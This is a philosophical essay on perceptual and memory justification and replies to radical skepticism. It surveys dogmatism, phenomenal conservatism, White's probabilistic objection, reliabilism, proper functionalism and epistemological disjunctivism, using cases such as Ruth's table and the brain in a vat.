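Prima facie justification is justification that a defeater could remove. Pryor counts only ordinary evidence as a defeater, such as evidence that the belief is false or that the person's eyes are malfunctioning. If the words "You are a brain in a vat" ran across the bottom of Ruth's visual field, she would have a defeater for her belief about the table. A skeptic's argument that she *could* be a brain in a vat is not, for Pryor, a defeater. He holds that if Ruth has no defeater, she is justified, all things considered,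 in believing what she sees.

Pryor limits the thesis to what experience represents directly. If Ruth sees a figure in a blue coat and believes that there is a policeman ahead, her justification depends partly on her background knowledge of how the police dress. Pryor leaves it to psychologists to determine whether people's experiences represent whole objects or only the surfaces facing them. If they represent only surfaces, Ruth needs further support to believe that there is a whole table in front of her. Skepticism about the external world still fails, however, because her experience justifies beliefs about surfaces, which are part of that world.

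Huemer defends a broader view, phenomenal conservatism, in *Compassionate Phenomenal Conservatism* (2007). On this view, if it seems to a person that p, and she has no defeaters, she thereby has at least some justification for believing p. The principle covers perceptual, memory, intellectual and introspective seemings. "Some" justification might be too little to make believing p more reasonable than suspending judgment, but Huemer seems to think that appearances usually provide enough, since his Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, *Phenomenal Conservatism*, describes trusting them as the rational default until grounds for doubt appear.

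Seemings are different from beliefs, since a straight stick half under water looks bent even to someone who knows it is straight. Phenomenal conservatism therefore does not let beliefs support themselves, whereas epistemic conservatism seems to. Richard Foley imagined someone who has almost enough evidence for p and believes it anyway. If believing p were itself a reason to believe p, her premature belief would supply the missing support, which is odd. It would not be similarly odd for an additional seeming to tip the balance.

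### Rejecting the demand for an inference

Dogmatism and phenomenal conservatism both contradict the inferential underdetermination principle. Their defenders can grant that Ruth's experience does not entail that there is a table, and that she cannot infer this by good reasoning. They can still say that her belief is justified because she has the experience and no defeater. On both views, the four-year-old who cannot follow an argument from experiences to tables is justified for the same reason.

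Pryor supports dogmatism by appealing to how natural it is. Someone who is asked why she thinks there is a hand in front of her will probably say that she can see it. Moretti's *In defence of dogmatism* adds that it would be strange for her to also mention reasons for trusting her faculties. Pryor also distinguishes being justified from being able to show that one is justified. He quotes Robert Audi's comparison with a small child, who can have a good character without being able to defend it against criticism.

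A skeptic can reply that people leave many things unsaid because everyone takes them for granted. Huemer therefore argues that rejecting phenomenal conservatism is self-defeating. People who reject it do so because it seems false to them, or seems to conflict with other things that seem true. A belief is justified only if whatever it rests on is a source of justification. So if seemings do not justify beliefs, their belief that phenomenal conservatism is false is unjustified.

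This shows at most that *some* seemings justify beliefs. A skeptic about perception could trust her intuitions about justification and still distrust her eyes. Laurence BonJour, though not a skeptic, favors intuition over perception in this way, partly because intuitions present their contents as necessary. Huemer answers that this helps only if a proposition's seeming necessary is a reason to think it is necessary. Anyone who accepts that has allowed a seeming to justify a belief, and should explain why visual seemings cannot do the same. This is a fair challenge, but a skeptic who presents her argument as a paradox does not have to meet it, because she need not endorse the premises.

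Some phenomenal conservatives hold that *all* justification comes from seemings. *The problem of mutual defeat in strong phenomenal conservatism* (2026) argues that this claim fails when seemings defeat each other, because we can deal with such cases only by relying on justified beliefs that do not ultimately come from seemings. Ruth's defenders need only the weaker claim that seemings are one source of justification.

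### Apparent memories

Pryor writes only about perception, but Huemer counts apparent memory as a kind of seeming. If Ruth seems to remember eating porridge this morning and has no reason to doubt it, phenomenal conservatism implies that she has some justification for believing that she ate it. She does not need an argument that her memory is reliable, or any independent evidence about the past.

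If the world began five minutes ago, a newly created Ruth would have the same apparent memory and so the same justification, although her belief would be false. This fits the view that deceived people are as reasonable as their undeceived twins, and it avoids the difficulty that preservation theories have with people who lack a past. But phenomenal conservatism is harder to apply to stored beliefs. Before anyone asks Ruth about Lima, nothing about Lima seems true to her, so a phenomenal conservative has to explain her justification in some other way or deny that she has any until the question comes up.

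### The table that might be white

An objection that Stewart Cohen raised in 2002 is that such views make some knowledge too easy to get. Suppose Ruth is in a furniture showroom and sees a table that looks red. She has not checked the lamps. She reasons:

1. This table is red.
2. If it is red, it is not a white table with red light shining on it.
3. So it is not a white table with red light shining on it.

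If dogmatism is true, the look of the table justifies Ruth in believing premise 1, even if she has no prior reason to rule out trick lighting. Premise 2 is obvious. So Ruth seems able to establish that there is no trick lighting just by looking at the table, even though it would look the same either way.

One could deny that the deduction gives Ruth any justification for its conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transmission of Justification and Warrant* (2013) separates closure from transmission. If Ruth is justified in believing the premises, closure requires only that she have justification for the conclusion from some source. Her justification transmits from premise 1 to the conclusion if she is justified in believing the conclusion at least partly *because* she is justified in believing the premise. The encyclopedia uses Crispin Wright's example of two indistinguishable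 twins, Jessica and Jocelyn. The fact that a girl looks like Jessica is a reason to think she is Jessica only if there is already a reason to think she is not Jocelyn. But if she is carrying Jessica's passport, someone who reads it can learn that she is Jessica and deduce that she is not Jocelyn.

Someone who thinks Ruth needs a prior reason to rule out red lights can say that her deduction resembles the inference from the girl's looks. Dogmatists cannot easily say this, because they deny that Ruth needs such a reason.

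Bergmann, who also thinks that perceptual beliefs are justified without inference, replies that the deduction is bad only when the person already has grounds for doubt. If Ruth has heard that the showroom uses colored lamps, she is not justified in believing premise 1, so she cannot use it. Without such grounds, she may draw the conclusion. Steup objects that the deduction looks just as bad when we stipulate that she has no doubts. He imagines giving a talk and seeing Bergmann in the audience. Steup would be justified in believing that the man is not an identical twin with the same interests, but only because he has known Bergmann for years and never heard of a twin. It would be silly to argue that the man looks like Bergmann and so is not the twin.

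Steup is right that people normally have better evidence than the deduction provides. This explains why the deduction seems useless, but it does not show that the deduction would be worthless to someone with no other evidence. The dogmatist can also explain why nobody would use the deduction to persuade a doubter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most philosophers in this debate now distinguish an argument's power to resolve doubt, which varies with the audience, from its power to transmit justification. The worry that the table would look the same under a red lamp remains, however, and White's objection makes it more precise.

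### Seemings with a track record

Steup would instead say that Ruth is justified because she has evidence that her seemings are reliable, which he requires for justification. Her evidence is a set of apparent memories that, in normal conditions, things that looked red to her have rarely turned out to be another color. On this account, she can deduce that the table is not white under a red lamp, but she was already justified in believing that, so the deduction adds no justification.

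Ruth built up this track record by using her senses, which is the circularity Steup defended with the clownfish and the sea anemone. He also compares it to learning the concept of knowledge. A child learns to pick out examples of knowledge and to grasp what knowledge requires at the same time, though each ability depends on the other. Similarly, infants find that things they can see can also be touched, heard and tasted. The senses confirm one another, and memory, introspection and reason later become part of this mutual support.

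The comparison with learning a concept has a weakness. A child can begin with a rough idea of knowledge and a few doubtful examples, then improve both. But on Steup's account, an infant's first visual and tactile seemings justify nothing, since they have no track record, and it is hard to see how their agreement could justify anything either. When two strangers independently tell the same story, we believe them partly because each stranger's word already provides some evidence, and Steup cannot say that about an infant's first seemings.

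His proposal is also little help against a skeptic about memory. The track record consists of apparent memories, which need their own track record, and Ruth has this second record only if she seems to remember it.

Dogmatists have a similar problem with track records. The course notes *Probabilistic anti-dogmatism* (2025) describe Roger White's imagined test of his own color vision. He looks at a series of cards and writes that this one looks red and is red, that one looks blue and is blue, and so on. He concludes from his perfect score that his color vision is reliable. The procedure is absurd because he could not have failed. But if how each card looks justifies a belief about its color, each line in his record is justified, and the lines together entail that he made no mistakes.

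A dogmatist might refuse to count any test that could not have gone badly. White replies that dogmatism still gives her justification for every step of the reasoning, so she is committed to a procedure that her own rule condemns. Steup's infants are in a better position because they can check sight against touch, and the two can disagree, as they do about a stick in water. Dogmatists can value such checks too, but they need to explain why a person with justification for every step has no justification for the conclusion. Steup leaves open how to distinguish good circular reasoning from bad.

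### White's objection from probability

In *Problems for Dogmatism*, White (2006) objects that an experience cannot justify a belief unless the person has independent justification for rejecting hypotheses on which she would have the same experience anyway. His main argument uses probabilities. Let p be the proposition that the table is red, E the proposition that it looks red to Ruth, and SH the hypothesis that the table is white but looks red because it is under a red light.

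Suppose that before she looks, P(SH) = 0.01 and P(E) = 0.5. Since SH entails E, P(E given SH) = 1. By Bayes' theorem:

P(SH given E) = P(SH) × P(E given SH) / P(E) = 0.01 × 1 / 0.5 = 0.02

So the probability that the table is white and under red light has doubled, and the probability that it is not has fallen from 0.99 to 0.98. Whenever a hypothesis with some initial probability entails an experience that was not already certain, having the experience raises the probability of the hypothesis and lowers the probability of its negation. Therefore E cannot justify Ruth in rejecting SH.

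White's next step concerns p itself. Because p entails that SH is false, p cannot be more probable than not-SH. After Ruth looks, P(p given E) is therefore at most 0.98, which is less than the 0.99 she began with for not-SH. To end up very confident that the table is red, she must already have been even more confident that it was not a white table under red light. The following numbers fit the example, if we assume that a red table is certain to look red:

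| | Before she looks | After it looks red |
|---|---|---|
| Red table | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| White table lit to look red | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Table that looks some other color | 0.50 | 0 |

The experience rules out the last row, but the odds of a red table against a white one under red light stay at 49 to 1. The calculation also works if SH is the hypothesis that Ruth is a brain in a vat with an experience of a red table. McBride's *A Puzzle for Dogmatism* (2017) raises a similar puzzle about a table that looks red.

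White supports the calculation with an example. While a man is asleep, someone draws one of three cards at random and follows its instructions, which are to replace his hands with perfect fakes, to leave them alone, or to cut them off and leave the stumps. When he wakes, he should be 2/3 confident that he does not have fake hands. He then lifts an arm and sees what looks like a hand. This rules out the stumps, so his confidence should drop to 1/2.

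Another of his arguments concerns what a dogmatist can predict. A "super-fake-hand" looks like a hand and magically prevents anyone from finding evidence that it is not one. Moore is about to raise his arms. If no hand appears, we will be justified in denying that he has a super-fake-hand. If one appears and something looks suspicious, we will also be justified in denying it, because a super-fake-hand would have left nothing suspicious. If a hand appears and nothing looks suspicious, dogmatism implies that we will be justified in believing that it is a hand, and so in denying that it is a super-fake. A dogmatist who knows all this in advance therefore seems to be justified in denying that Moore has a super-fake-hand before he moves. She may be able to accept that, because she claims only that an ordinary person's justification does not *depend* on having ruled out such things, not that philosophers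 who reflect on dogmatism can never rule them out.

The probability argument does not show that anyone should be a skeptic, because Ruth may have been justified in rejecting SH before she looked. Her justification could be what Wright (2007), in *The Perils of Dogmatism*, calls entitlement, a rational warrant that does not come from evidence.

### Replies to White

Nicholas Silins accepts the calculation but denies that it refutes dogmatism. Whenever Ruth's experience justifies a belief, she is also justified in believing that she exists, but her belief about the table does not rest on that. In the same way, she might always have prior justification for rejecting SH without her justification for believing that the table is red coming from it. Moretti finds this unconvincing because White's result is that her prior confidence in not-SH must be *higher* than her later confidence in p, and the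 most natural explanation is that the later confidence depends on the prior confidence. Nothing comparable connects her belief about the table with her belief that she exists.

Moretti's own reply is that White models how Ruth should respond to learning that the table *looks* red, a proposition about her own mind, whereas dogmatism concerns the experience itself, which represents the table as red. SH predicts that the table will look red but is incompatible with its being red. So the experience could count against SH even though the belief that she has the experience counts for it.

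Miller, in *How to Be a Bayesian Dogmatist*, develops a similar idea mathematically. The laws of probability determine how Ruth should adjust her other opinions once experience has changed some of them, but not which opinions experience should change first. A dogmatist can say that her experience directly raises her confidence that the table is red, for example from 0.49 to 0.98. The probability that the table is *not* red then falls from 0.51 to 0.02. If the possibilities in which it is not red keep their relative probabilities, the probability of SH becomes 0.02 × (0.01/0.51), or about 0.0004. The probability of not-SH therefore rises from 0.99 to about 0.9996.

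This shows that dogmatism is consistent with the laws of probability, but the increase in the probability of p is an assumption of the calculation. Someone who doubts that the experience should make p more probable relative to SH will see no reason to accept that assumption. The card example also remains awkward, because Moretti has to say that the man's experience briefly justifies him in believing that his hand is not a fake, until he reflects that he is having the experience and his confidence drops to 1/2. It seems more natural to say that his experience never gave him a reason to believe that the hand is not a fake.

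In a later reply, Pryor instead changes the theory of probability. As Moretti describes it, Pryor wants to model people who can conceive of a skeptical hypothesis "but are wholly uninformed about it". In the standard theory, confidence in SH and confidence in not-SH must add up to 1, so someone with little confidence in not-SH must have a lot in SH. Pryor uses a "superadditive" measure, on which the two can add up to less than 1. Ruth can then begin with little confidence in either, and the experience can increase her justification for not-SH. Brian Weatherson gets a similar result with imprecise probabilities and a different rule for updating them.

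This is a plausible description of someone who has no idea how likely demons are. It does not fit the man with the three cards, who knows exactly how likely each alternative is, so Pryor can accept White's verdict in that case. The question is whether Ruth is really uninformed about skeptical hypotheses.

White's result, stated generally, is that learning that it appears that p can never raise the probability of "if it appears that p, then p". His proof depends on classical logic, in which every proposition is either true or false. In *Dogmatism, Probability and Logical Uncertainty*, Jehle and Weatherson (2012) show that the proof fails in intuitionistic logic, which does not accept that principle, and can fail even for someone slightly unsure which logic is correct. They think it would be unreasonable to demand complete certainty about logic. But it would be strange if Ruth's right to trust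 her eyes depended on a doubt about logic that few people have had.

Moretti sees a further difficulty for dogmatism as a reply to the skeptic. He thinks that once Ruth reflects on her experience, her belief that she is having it replaces the experience as her evidence, at least if she can tell how strongly that belief supports p. To tell this, she needs prior probabilities for the skeptical hypotheses. If nobody can have these without relying on perception, her experience still justifies her in believing p, and dogmatism answers the skeptic. But if the explanatory virtues of hypotheses can settle their prior probabilities, her belief about the experience replaces it as her evidence. The answer to the skeptic then comes from the priors, as in Huemer's argument against the brain-in-a-vat hypothesis, and dogmatism is useful mainly for explaining how children and other unreflective people are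 justified.

### Seemings that come from wishes or bias

Even someone untroubled by White's argument may think that dogmatism and phenomenal conservatism imply that too many beliefs are justified. Susanna Siegel's example is Jill, who believes for no good reason that Jack is angry. Her belief makes his ordinary expression look angry to her. She does not know this, and she has no defeater. According to phenomenal conservatism, the way Jack now looks to her gives her some justification for believing that he is angry, even though that same unjustified belief made him look that way.

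Pryor considered the influence of beliefs on experience in reply to a different objection, that justification from experience must come from background beliefs. A carrot may look more orange to someone who believes it is a carrot, but that does not show that her justification for believing it is orange rests on her belief about carrots. Sunglasses also affect how things look, without justifying anything. This is a good answer to that objection, but it is less helpful with Jill, because her belief about Jack is irrational and sunglasses cannot be.

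Defenders of phenomenal conservatism usually accept that Jill has justification and explain why she still seems at fault. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Matthew Skene's suggestion that people confuse an irrational believer with an irrational belief. Chris Tucker thinks that Jill can be justified but blameworthy, and that she lacks something else that knowledge requires. Huemer compares her to someone who unknowingly caused his own hallucination by an earlier action and can only go by how things look to him now.

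The comparison with a hallucination has some force, but a drug can cause a hallucination without any bad reasoning. Jill began with an unjustified opinion, and the only change is that it now affects what she sees as well as what she believes. Anyone who claims that her new experience gives her a reason for that opinion has to explain why the same bias should provide more support once it affects her experience.

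Memory provides a more ordinary case. Suppose wishful thinking once led Ruth to believe that her grandfather had played professional soccer. Years later she has forgotten how she came to believe it, but she seems to remember that he did. Phenomenal conservatism implies that she now has some justification, even though her position has improved only because she forgot. But people have forgotten how they learned most of what they know about their families, and it would be harsh to call those beliefs unjustified.

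In Peter Markie's odder example, a man looks at a walnut tree and, because of a brain malfunction, it just seems to him that somebody planted it on April 24, 1914. Huemer answers that any normal adult would have a defeater, since he knows that nobody can tell a tree's planting date by looking at it. If the man lacks that knowledge, the case is so strange that Huemer doubts whether our intuitions about it are reliable. This reply works better for the walnut tree than for Jill, whose mistake is common.

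None of these examples directly supports the inferential underdetermination principle. We could say that Jill's experience fails to justify her belief because an irrational belief produced that experience, and still say that Ruth's experience of the table justifies her belief without an argument. But this restriction is a problem for anyone who thinks that justification depends only on how things seem. Jill cannot tell from her experience that bias has shaped it, and someone who sees Jack when he really is angry might have an experience exactly like hers. If only the second person is justified, the difference lies in how each experience came about. Reliabilists, who tie justification to the reliability of a belief's source, have long thought this kind of fact important.

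## Whether reliable or properly working faculties are enough

If bias spoils Jill's belief that Jack is angry, the fault lies in something she cannot detect by reflection. Externalists about justification think that faults in beliefs often lie in such things. Bergmann's *Externalist Responses to Skepticism* defines externalism as denying both that a person must be aware of what makes her belief justified and that her mental states settle whether it is justified. On this view, two people could have the same mental states and base their beliefs on them in the same way, although only one of them is justified.

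### Reliabilism

The best-known externalist theory is reliabilism. In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Alvin Goldman (1979) observes that wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalization produce many errors, while perception, memory and good reasoning mostly produce true beliefs. He concludes that a belief's justification depends on the reliability of the process that produces or sustains it. The process need not be perfect, and justification comes in degrees. Someone who sees a mountain goat clearly from thirty yards away is better justified in believing it is there than someone who glimpses one in the distance.

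Goldman's theory has separate rules for processes that start from other beliefs and processes that do not:

- If a belief comes from a process that does not start from other beliefs, it is justified when the process is reliable, meaning that it tends to produce true beliefs.
- If a belief comes from a process that starts from other beliefs, it is justified when those beliefs are justified and the process is conditionally reliable.

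Ruth's belief about the table falls under the rule for processes that do not start from beliefs. If her eyesight is reliable, the belief is justified, even if she could not argue for it and has never thought about her eyes. Reliabilists therefore reject premise 1 of the inferential argument, the inferential underdetermination principle. Dogmatists reject it too, but they think the experience justifies the belief by its own nature, whereas reliabilists think the experience helps justify it only because beliefs formed in response to such experiences are usually true.

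Reliabilists can also deny premise 4 of the comparative argument, that Ruth is justified only if her evidence justifies her belief. On their view, a reliable process could justify her belief even if her evidence did not favor a table over a vat.

For memory, they can reject premise 1. They can also reject premise 3, as can others who think that memory preserves justification. On Goldman's theory, Ruth's belief that Lima is in Peru is still justified if it was justified when she learned it and her memory is conditionally reliable. The same rule applies to her belief about the porridge if she formed it at breakfast and her memory preserved it. But if her memory constructed the belief later from stored experiences, the rule for perception applies instead, because the process did not start from a belief.

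Reliabilists still have to say which process produced a belief. Ruth's belief came from vision, but it also came from a narrower process, vision of furniture in good light. Goldman saw that if we describe a process narrowly enough, it occurs only once and is either perfectly reliable or perfectly unreliable. In *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, Beddor (2026) treats this "generality problem" as one of the main challenges to reliabilism. But it does little to help the radical skeptic, because if the world is roughly as we think, Ruth's way of forming beliefs about tables is reliable on any sensible description.

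### A victim with our experiences

In 1983 Stewart Cohen and Keith Lehrer published an objection that still dominates the debate about reliabilism. In Graham's version, from *The New Evil Demon Problem at 40*, Norma is walking around a park and forming true beliefs about what she sees. Vicki has exactly the same experiences, but she is floating in a vat while a computer deceives her. Almost all of Vicki's perceptual beliefs are false, so the process that produces them is unreliable, and simple reliabilism implies that they are unjustified. But many people judge that Vicki is as justified as Norma.

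Some reliabilists accept that Vicki's beliefs are unjustified and say that she is merely blameless. Beddor illustrates the difference with a driver whose speedometer has just broken and reads 59 when he is doing 61 in a 60 zone. He breaks the limit but has a good excuse. Beddor doubts that this captures our judgment about Vicki. When it seems to her that she is sipping coffee, she would do no better to deny it or suspend judgment, so she appears to be believing as she should. A reliabilist could answer that believing is the most sensible response from her perspective but still a hopeless way for her to reach the truth. Part of the disagreement is then about whether to use "justification" for what makes sense from the believer's perspective or for what is a good way to reach the truth.

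Other reliabilists agree that Vicki is justified, but revise the circumstances in which a process must be reliable. In 1986 Goldman proposed that it must be reliable in "normal worlds", possible worlds that fit our general beliefs about the actual one. He gave this up two years later, partly because of an example he credited to Cohen, in which beings detect distant events by clairvoyance waves, as we detect nearby ones by light. Their beliefs could surely be justified, although clairvoyance is not reliable in normal worlds.

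Ernest Sosa instead measures reliability in the speaker's world. We can truly call Vicki's beliefs justified because perception is reliable in our world. But Graham objects that Vicki would speak falsely if she called her own beliefs justified. It is hard to accept that she would be wrong and we would be right when she and we make the same claim about the same beliefs.

### Working properly in the wrong place

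Proper functionalists hold that a belief's standing depends on whether the faculties behind it are working as they should. They think of these faculties as having functions, much as a healthy heart in a surgeon's dish still has the function of pumping blood, though it has no blood to pump. Alvin Plantinga developed the view as an account of warrant, which is whatever must be added to a true belief to make it knowledge. He also required suitable surroundings, so on his view Vicki's beliefs lack warrant. Bergmann's account of justification drops that requirement. The faculties must work properly and be of a kind that reliably produces true beliefs in the surroundings they suit, but the person need not be in those surroundings.

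Vicki's visual system processes the computer's signals just as it would signals from a park. It is working properly, but in the wrong environment, so her beliefs are justified although they are false. The clairvoyant beings' beliefs are justified too. Like reliabilists, proper functionalists reject the inferential underdetermination principle. If Ruth's eyes and memory work properly, she needs no argument to justify her beliefs about the table or the porridge.

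Graham asks why a faculty's success in normal surroundings should give any warrant to beliefs formed in a vat. His Scottish banknotes would buy coffee in Glasgow, but that does not make them worth anything in a New Jersey cafe. His answer relies on an account of functions. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because they exist today as a result of earlier hearts pumping blood. If perception likewise exists because it reliably produced true beliefs, then it works properly when it works the way it did when it produced them. Graham therefore distinguishes grades of warrant. Vicki's beliefs have the lowest grade, which requires only proper functioning, but not the higher grades, which also require normal surroundings.

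This explains why Vicki's beliefs are better than wishful thinking without implying that they are likely to be true. But it makes justification depend on history. Beddor imagines a victim whose ancestors also lived under the demon's control, so their vision never tracked anything. The victim's vision then seems to have no truth-related function, which would make the victim's beliefs unjustified. Russell's hypothesis creates the same difficulty for memory. If Ruth came into being five minutes ago, her memory has no past successes to give it a function. Graham thinks that functions can arise quickly, through learning or by helping to keep an organism alive, and a creator's design might also supply them. Without such a design, a newly made Ruth would still have no justification at first. Most people who consider Vicki justified will think the new Ruth is too, so proper functionalism only partly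 fits the judgment that made it attractive.

Nagel (2022), in *Responding to how things seem*, questions the judgment itself, which she thinks follows from Bergmann's assumption that a person's evidence consists of experiences. Bergmann supports that assumption by imagining a demon who destroys a basketball while someone is looking at it and instantly replaces the sight of it with a matching hallucination. The person's belief that the ball is there continues undisturbed, so Bergmann infers that it was a response to the experience all along. Nagel answers that the belief was a response to the ball until the demon intervened, and then became an unfitting response to the demon. She is right that the example does not establish what ordinary beliefs respond to. But it is still hard to say what else the victim should have believed.

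Critics also deny that reliability is *sufficient* for justification. Laurence BonJour described Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant with no evidence that he has this power. Norman gets a hunch that the president is in New York and believes it. His belief seems unjustified. In Lehrer's similar case, a surgeon secretly implants a device that gives a patient accurate beliefs about the temperature. Graham replies that the device did not become part of the patient in a way that gives it a function *for him*. This restriction seems reasonable, and it does not exclude Ruth's eyes and memory, since they were not implanted.

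### Whether "if" is good enough

All these theories imply that Ruth is justified *if* her faculties are reliable or work properly. Barry Stroud and Richard Fumerton complain that this leaves the philosophical question open, because we wanted to know whether our faculties meet that condition. Pritchard and Ranalli, in *On Metaepistemological Scepticism*, show that the two want different things.

Fumerton wants assurance, and he does not think perception's own track record can provide it: "You cannot use perception to justify the reliability of perception!" He thinks a person gets assurance from acquaintance, a direct awareness of the fact that makes her belief true. When she is in pain, she is directly aware of the pain itself and has nothing further to ask. He denies that anyone is acquainted with facts about tables, since someone hallucinating a table could have the same justification for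 believing it is there.

Stroud accepts that people see tables and thereby know that there are tables. He wants to understand how anyone could know about the world if perception provided only experiences. On that assumption, he compares the externalist to a man gazing into a crystal ball. Each says that he has knowledge if what he is aware of is reliably connected with the world, and each believes that it is. Stroud concludes that neither understands his supposed knowledge better than the other, even if only one is right about the connection.

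Externalists answer that the condition only has to hold, and nobody has to show that it does. Insisting that Ruth first establish that her eyes are reliable brings back a requirement that externalists reject. Beddor adds that the skeptic says justification is impossible *whatever* the world is like, so one can refute that claim just by describing how people could have justified beliefs if the world were as common sense takes it to be.

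Externalists can also defend the claim that Ruth's eyes are reliable, not only what follows if they are. She may believe that they are reliable, and a reliable process may have produced that belief too. This is another case of the easy knowledge that troubles dogmatists, and Bergmann again defends it for people who have no real doubts. He concedes that it may be impossible to persuade a crystal gazer whose beliefs are consistent and seem to confirm one another. He still thinks the gazer is unjustified, because gazing, unlike perception, is unreliable.

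This is a sound defense against the underdetermination argument because premise 1 is a claim about what justification requires. If reliabilism is true, premise 1 is false, even if nobody can prove that perception is reliable. But reliabilism does not imply that Ruth is justified. A reliabilist who came to think that perception usually misleads us would have to agree with the skeptic's conclusion.

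### Justification that nobody has checked

Bergmann argues that internalists who avoid skepticism are no better off. If a belief were justified only when the believer had verified, or could verify, that its support was adequate, the regress he raised against Steup would leave no belief justified. To avoid this result, we must allow that some beliefs are justified because they meet a condition that the believer has not verified. Her belief can then seem to her to meet the condition when it does not, unless feeling confident is enough to meet it.

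The skeptic can then ask any such philosopher how she knows that her beliefs meet the condition she proposes. Fumerton faces this question too, because he accepts that a person can think she is acquainted with a fact when she is not. A demon could make it seem obvious to her that her visual image contains exactly 47 speckles when it does not. Even if she retreats to beliefs that cannot be false, such as "I am experiencing *that*", the demon could leave her unable to distinguish infallible beliefs from fallible ones. So Fumerton also has to say that she is justified *if* she is acquainted with the fact. Echeverri argues that epistemological disjunctivists face the same problem.

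Fumerton could answer that the comparison holds only when something goes wrong. A person who really is acquainted with her pain is directly aware of it, but a person whose eyes are reliable is not directly aware of their reliability. That difference is real, but it does not answer Bergmann's point that acquaintance justifies a belief even if no one checks that the acquaintance is present.

Bergmann's argument is less of a problem for Stroud, because he never claimed that some rival theory would do better. *Lecture Supplement on Barry Stroud's "Understanding Human Knowledge In General"* (Hauptli 2013) quotes a passage in which Stroud suggests that however much we learned about knowledge, "there might still be nothing that could satisfy us" as a philosophical understanding of it. Bergmann's argument somewhat supports this suspicion. But a person can lack that kind of understanding and still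 have justified beliefs, so Stroud's dissatisfaction is not a reason to accept radical skepticism.

### Knowledge that rests on reasons

Pritchard has a rejoinder for externalists who say that knowledge does not require supporting reasons. As Smith reports it, the skeptic can restate the comparative argument so that it concerns only rationally grounded knowledge, which by definition does require them:

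1. Ruth has rationally grounded knowledge that there is a table only if her rational support favors this over her being a brain in a vat.
2. Her rational support does not favor it.
3. So she does not have rationally grounded knowledge that there is a table.

An externalist can no longer object that some knowledge doesn't require reasons, because the argument is not about such knowledge. She could accept the conclusion and say that Ruth knows there is a table much as a small child or an animal might. Smith thinks most externalists would find this too extreme, and it does seem to concede a lot. Ruth would have no better reason to believe in her table than to believe she was in a vat. The same would be true of a doctor's diagnosis or a physicist's measurement, since a vat hypothesis can be a rival to those too. Few people who want their beliefs to be justified would be content with reliability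 if it meant giving up their reasons.

However, externalists can deny premise 2, because they can be externalists about reasons too. Beddor explores ways to explain evidence in terms of reliability. For instance, a person's evidence might be the mental states her reliable processes start from. An externalist could add that Ruth's experience favors a table over a vat because people who believe in tables on the basis of such experiences are usually right, while people who concluded that they were in vats would usually be wrong. Pritchard could object that Ruth cannot tell this by reflection, but he would need a separate argument that reasons must be open to reflection.

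The restatement therefore causes the most trouble for those who try to do without reasons. It causes little for Bergmann, because he already counts experiences as evidence and holds that perceptual beliefs are justified when they are fitting responses to that evidence. He does need to defend the claim that believing there is a table is the fitting response to Ruth's experience, and that believing there is a vat is not.

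## Whether our evidence or our concepts rule out global error

Dogmatists, reliabilists and defenders of the explanatory argument can all accept that Ruth has the same evidence as a brain in a vat. Other philosophers deny this, holding that when Ruth sees the table in good light, her evidence guarantees that there is a table, and that no brain in a vat has evidence like that. A different reply, from the theory of meaning, is that a brain that had spent its whole life in a vat would not have mostly false beliefs about tables, because its thoughts would be about something in its own world.

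### Seeing that there is a table

The "highest common factor" assumption, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, is that seeing a table and having a perfect hallucination of one are the same kind of experience, differing only in their connection to the world. John McDowell has argued against an epistemological version of this assumption since 1982. On his view, when it looks to Ruth as if there is a table, either she sees that there is one or it merely looks that way to her. She may be unable to tell which, but it does not follow that when she does see a table, she has no better reason to believe it is there than someone who is hallucinating.

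Pritchard's version of this view is epistemological disjunctivism. He claims that in the best cases of perceptual knowledge, a person knows p because she has a reason that is factive, meaning that nobody can have it unless p is true, and reflectively accessible, meaning that she can know by reflection that she has it. Ruth's reason is that she *sees that* there is a table. Her envatted twin has only the weaker reason that she seems to see one. They therefore have different evidence, and Ruth's favors the hypothesis that there is a table over the hypothesis that she is envatted.

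Pritchard (2018), in *Book Symposium*, rejects an assumption he calls the insularity of reasons, which holds that even in the best case, our rational support for beliefs about the world is compatible with most of those beliefs being false. He considers it a doubtful piece of theory that people have mistaken for common sense. Everyday conversation gives him some support. In an example from Echeverri, Ricardo phones to ask whether Lara is at work, and her colleague looks toward her office and says he can see that she is. The colleague could not truly say this if Lara were at home. A skeptic can reply that speakers cite what they see because they take it for granted that they are not hallucinating.

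Kwok, Ryan and Mi (2022), in *An Epistemological Disjunctivist Account of Memory Knowledge*, review Pritchard's replies to several objections. One is that if Ruth can know by reflection both that she sees that there is a table and that nobody can see this unless it is true, she seems able to discover that there is a table just by reflecting. Pritchard replies that she got her reason by using her eyes, and that reflection only lets her notice a reason she already has.

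Another worry is that seeing that there is a table may be a way of knowing it, in which case Ruth would know because she knows. Pritchard denies that seeing that something is so always brings knowledge, because someone who wrongly thinks she is hallucinating can see that there is a table and not believe it. Milburn and Moon mention another solution, due to Craig French, on which Ruth's reason is that she sees a table. Seeing a table requires that a table be there, but a person can see one without knowing that it is a table.

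### Evidence as knowledge

In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Williamson argues that a person's evidence is exactly what she knows, so he does not need to separate seeing from knowing. If Ruth knows by sight that there is a table, that fact is part of her evidence. Her twin does not know this, because there is no table in the twin's case. The twin's evidence includes, at most, that there appears to be a table.

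Williamson also offers a diagnosis of why people think the evidence must be the same. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. A person can always know what her evidence is.
2. Suppose that her evidence in the bad case differed from her evidence in the good case.
3. Then in the bad case she could notice the difference and infer that she was not in the good case.
4. But a victim of a skeptical hypothesis cannot work this out.
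5. So her evidence is the same in both cases.

Williamson rejects step 1, even for evidence that consists of experiences. He imagines a man who feels cold at dawn and hot at noon, and who warms up too slowly to notice any change from one moment to the next. If the man can know that he feels cold whenever he does, then he can know it at dawn. Williamson argues that if he knows it at one moment, he must still feel cold a moment later, since otherwise he came too close to error to have known. Repeating this reasoning for each moment leads to the false conclusion that he still feels cold at noon. So at some moment he feels cold and cannot know it. Critics dispute the claim about coming too close to error. But if Williamson is right, nobody can defend the sameness of evidence by saying that we must always be able to identify our evidence.

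This diagnosis blocks one argument for the skeptic's premise, but it does not show that Ruth has the better evidence. On Williamson's view, she has better evidence only if she knows that there is a table, and the skeptic denies that she knows this. His view is therefore more useful for Pryor's modest project of finding a faulty premise than for persuading a doubter.

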